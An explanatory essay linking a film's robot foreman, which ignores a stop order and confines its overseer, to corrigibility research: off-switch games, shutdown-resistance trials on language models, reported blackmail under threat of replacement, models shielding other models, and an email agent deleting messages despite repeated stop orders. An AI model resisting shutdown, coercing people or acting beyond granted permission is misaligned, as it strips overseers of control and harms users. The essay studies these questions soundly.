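The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. A machine may work so fast that its owners understand what it is doing only after it has finished. If they cannot step in once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful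 imitation of it".

One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Facility 444 is a similar factory on a larger scale, building a city that has no customer between the two coups.

Wiener also saw that a working off switch is not enough, because the owner may not know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. The company has the same problem once it loses contact with the site, and so does Sugioka at the end.

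Wiener warned about machines that act faster than their owners can respond, but 444-1 gives Sugioka several days to argue. Wiener also wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. This applies to Aloana, where governments change faster than news of them reaches the site.

### Why a machine might resist

Wiener's factory does nothing to stop its owner from turning it off. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an advanced machine probably would, whatever its goal, because it could hardly reach that goal once turned off. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains that even a robot indifferent to its own survival has to avoid shutdown if shutdown would keep it from its goal. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier said of a robot on an errand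 that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Suppose a machine scores 1 for finishing its project and 0 otherwise. If it accepts a stop order, it scores 0, but if it resists and has a 5% chance of finishing, its expected score is 0.05. It therefore resists, however small its chance of finishing, because cost, damage and the owner's wishes don't affect its score. 444-1 behaves much like this machine. It keeps building even though robots are exploding all over the site and it can't have much chance of delivering on time.

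An obvious remedy is to give the machine some credit for accepting shutdown, but the right amount is hard to set. If the credit is below 0.05, the machine in the example still resists shutdown. If it is above 0.05, the machine has a reason to cause its own shutdown. At exactly 0.05 it has no preference, and so no reason to keep the switch working. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this problem in "Corrigibility" (2015), a paper named after their word for a machine's willingness to accept correction. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result in that paper was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

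Halting a machine that learns from experience can also change what it learns. If people keep halting a robot whenever it goes outdoors, it may learn to stay inside, which nobody intended. In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that, with limits on how often people interrupt, some learning methods still arrive at the behaviour they would have learned without any interruptions. Such a machine is interruptible in one important sense, because the halts don't distort what it learns, but this doesn't give it an incentive to be halted.

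### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty about what is best for a human can give a robot a reason to let the human switch it off. They model a game between a human and a robot that is trying to do what is best for the human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot moves first and can go ahead with its plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

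Suppose continuing a building project is worth +10 to the company if a client still wants it (probability 0.6) and -20 if nobody does (probability 0.4).

| Robot's choice | Client wants the project (0.6) | Nobody wants it (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue regardless | +10 | -20 | -2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let an informed human decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |
| Let a human decide who errs with probability e | 10(1 - e) | -20e | 6 - 14e |

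An informed human allows the project when it is worth having and stops it when it isn't, so by deferring, the robot gets the good outcome and avoids the bad one. It defers because the human's decision is evidence about the value of its work, and it needs no special respect for authority to do so.

If the human decides wrongly with probability e, either stopping a good project or letting a bad one run, the value of deferring falls to 6 - 14e. Deferring is still better than stopping outright as long as e is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, the robot does better to switch itself off without asking. With these numbers, continuing regardless is always worse than stopping.

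Sugioka isn't foolish, but his information dates from when he left head office, and a counter-revolution can make it wrong overnight. This is one source of e. If 444-1 put the chance of such an error at one in ten, deferring to him would still be worth 4.6. Even at one in three, it would be worth about 1.3. So Sugioka's outdated information doesn't mean that a sensible robot should have ignored him. His mistake is also the less harmful kind, since wrongly stopping the project forfeits 10 while wrongly continuing loses 20. In practice the loss might be smaller still, because the company could restart a halted site when the news arrived, a possibility the one-round game leaves out.

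A machine that is certain of its goal has nothing to learn from a human's order to stop. If 444-1, the robot foreman, is certain that the project is worth +10, continuing yields 10 and deferring to Sugioka yields 10(1 - e), where e is the chance that he wrongly stops the work. Deferring is worse unless Sugioka never errs, so to the foreman his stop order can only do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human who presses the off switch for a reason with a bolt of lightning that happens to hit it, and 444-1 treats Sugioka's order like the lightning strike.

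They also derive a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The advantage of deferring to the human over the robot's next best option is σ²s - |μ|c. Here μ is the robot's average estimate of its plan's value, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. The probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess is c, and s is how strongly the human's approval depends on the plan's real value. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. If the robot has no uncertainty, the first term is zero, leaving only the loss.

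This means that, under the model, a robot should sometimes ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But 444-1, if it reasoned at all, would probably consider Sugioka's judgement as poor as the toddler's and ignore him for the same reason.

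Adding more doubt is only a partial solution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful. A foreman that consulted Japan about every girder would be safe but would build little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, which would be a problem for automating a city.

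They also acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about its objective only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide. In the film, a foreman robot that could hear the Aloanan news would know more than Sugioka by the end, and would have a better reason to keep him locked in the office.

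### Tests on language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, have resisted shutdown in experiments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. In the worst case, a model did so 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

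The models differed a great deal, and the wording and position of the instruction to allow shutdown also mattered. The models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing orders, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising, because one would expect standing orders to carry more weight.

The team, from the non-profit Palisade Research, had published its first results in 2025. In July of that year, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded with their own investigation. They suspected that the models had been given conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. In their version of the test, a model works through a series of maths problems and has to submit all the answers at the end. Partway through, it receives a warning that asking for the next problem will shut the machine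 down. A model that allows the shutdown can't submit its answers, so it can't do both things its user asked for.

They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions and changed little except the instructions.

| Conditions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
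| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% is less serious than it looks because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or hand it in early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The fourth row matters most for their argument. If the model had a drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have brought out that drive, but it didn't. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each, under the clarified instructions and when the request came after the task.

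The model's written reasoning supports this explanation. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote about finding a way to complete the task or at least save its progress. It also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle in 33% of the failures without the advance instruction and in 89% of the much smaller number with it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and is poor evidence that models pursue an agenda of their own. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and they expected that resistance could return in a modified test.

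Palisade's researchers agreed about the cause, and said they had never claimed to have found a survival drive. But they disagreed that clearer instructions would solve the problem, because such instructions had not eliminated resistance in their own tests. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified wording in their version of the test, it worked less well than their own wording. A safeguard that depends so much on phrasing is hard to trust, even if one phrasing scored 100%.

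The reply explains the behaviour without a survival instinct, but this doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, which doesn't assume one. A model that obstructs shutdown to finish some maths problems is doing what the coffee-fetching robot would do. It is more reassuring that the goal came from the prompt, because whoever writes the prompt can add an exception. A goal that a model learned in training and kept across tasks would be much harder to override.

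Other experiments are harder to explain by an unfinished task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that most of the models it tested in a fictional company used blackmail when they faced replacement, even without an assigned goal. Fortune (2026) described research at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned this behavior from human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. 444-1, by contrast, works its fellow machines until they explode.

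All the models named in the two shutdown studies date from 2025, so their scores may not hold for the systems in use at the end of 2026.

### The email agent that kept deleting

In February 2026 several outlets reported that an AI agent had kept deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, after she told it to stop. The reports were essentially accurate. The agent was OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a user's computer and accounts. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account on his blog, with a description of her screenshots.

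Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began clearing out old messages anyway. Within three minutes she asked what it was doing, told it not to, and twice told it to stop, the second time in capitals, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, where she ended the processes.

The reports differ on whether the agent deleted any emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) mentions hundreds of deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete them. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says the agent moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive. People can often recover messages from either, which probably explains the difference.

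Yue identified the cause as compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. Her instruction to wait for approval had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shorter version left the instruction out.

Yue's explanation is more plausible than the agent's own, which seems to contradict it. According to The Daily Star, when Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question had just repeated the instruction, and language models readily agree with accusations, so the reply is weak evidence.

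Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages, since Yue sent them while it was already deleting. It may not have read new messages until it had finished its current batch, though none of these accounts confirms that. 3DTested, a technology site, reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the single word "stop". Her messages were in ordinary language and all contained other words, so if the readers were right, none of them would have triggered the command.

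The most likely reason the agent didn't stop is that the order never effectively reached it. That makes it a poor match for 444-1, which hears Sugioka perfectly well. Yue is a better match for Sugioka, since both start by giving instructions to the machine causing the trouble and end up running to the hardware.

Her solution worked because it did not need the agent's cooperation. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends the same principle for robots whose decisions come from a language model. It proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails.

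### Microsoft's rules on stopping

Developers have begun writing guidance that requires their models to accept shutdown. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI (Revell, "Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount", 2026). BNN Bloomberg's "Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control" (2026) reports that models must never resist correction or shutdown and must count any violation of the code as a failure. THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", published the same month, adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

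The rule about failure addresses the cause of the 5% problem. A machine that scores 1 for finishing by any means has a reason to resist being stopped. That reason disappears if finishing through resistance scores 0, the same as stopping. Under such a code, 444-1 could have missed its deadline without doing anything wrong, and completing the city after locking up the company's representative would have counted as a failure.

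The draft also gives a model no interests of its own that could weigh against an order to stop. According to BNN Bloomberg, it states that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models says the company is "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status.

Microsoft invited comments for six weeks and intends to use a revised code in training from 2027, so it can't yet show whether the rules work. A rule in a training document is also weaker than one in a conventional program, because the model has to learn it. Microsoft doesn't seem to take success for granted, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February, already lists loss of control among the risks it assesses, including the possibility that people can no longer reliably shut a model down.

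### A fixed program and a learned one

444-1 has a fixed program. Its makers gave it a schedule, probably with no rule for cancelling it, and it gives Sugioka the same answer for days. It resembles the simplest game-playing machines of Wiener's time, which judged every position by the same weights and seemed rigid to their opponents. Other machines adjusted their weights using records of past games, so tricks that had once beaten them stopped working. After 10 to 20 hours of play, one such checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it.

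Developers train today's language models on vast amounts of text and then reward them for good work, which includes finishing tasks. A model's reaction to a stop order results from all this training, so engineers cannot look it up in a list of rules. At Facility 444, an engineer with access to the program could in principle solve the problem by adding the missing rule. A language model's developer can train it on such a rule, but then has to test whether the model has learned it.

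The models also interpret their instructions in context, which 444-1 does not. With a few added instructions, Gemini went from rarely complying at once to always doing so, while days of argument have no effect on the foreman. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a model that depends on an instruction can fail when that instruction is lost, as happened with Yue's large inbox but would never have happened with 444-1.

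The film's robots are also much easier to predict than language models. A language model can comply with a request in one run and resist the same request in another, which is why Schlatter and colleagues needed so many trials.
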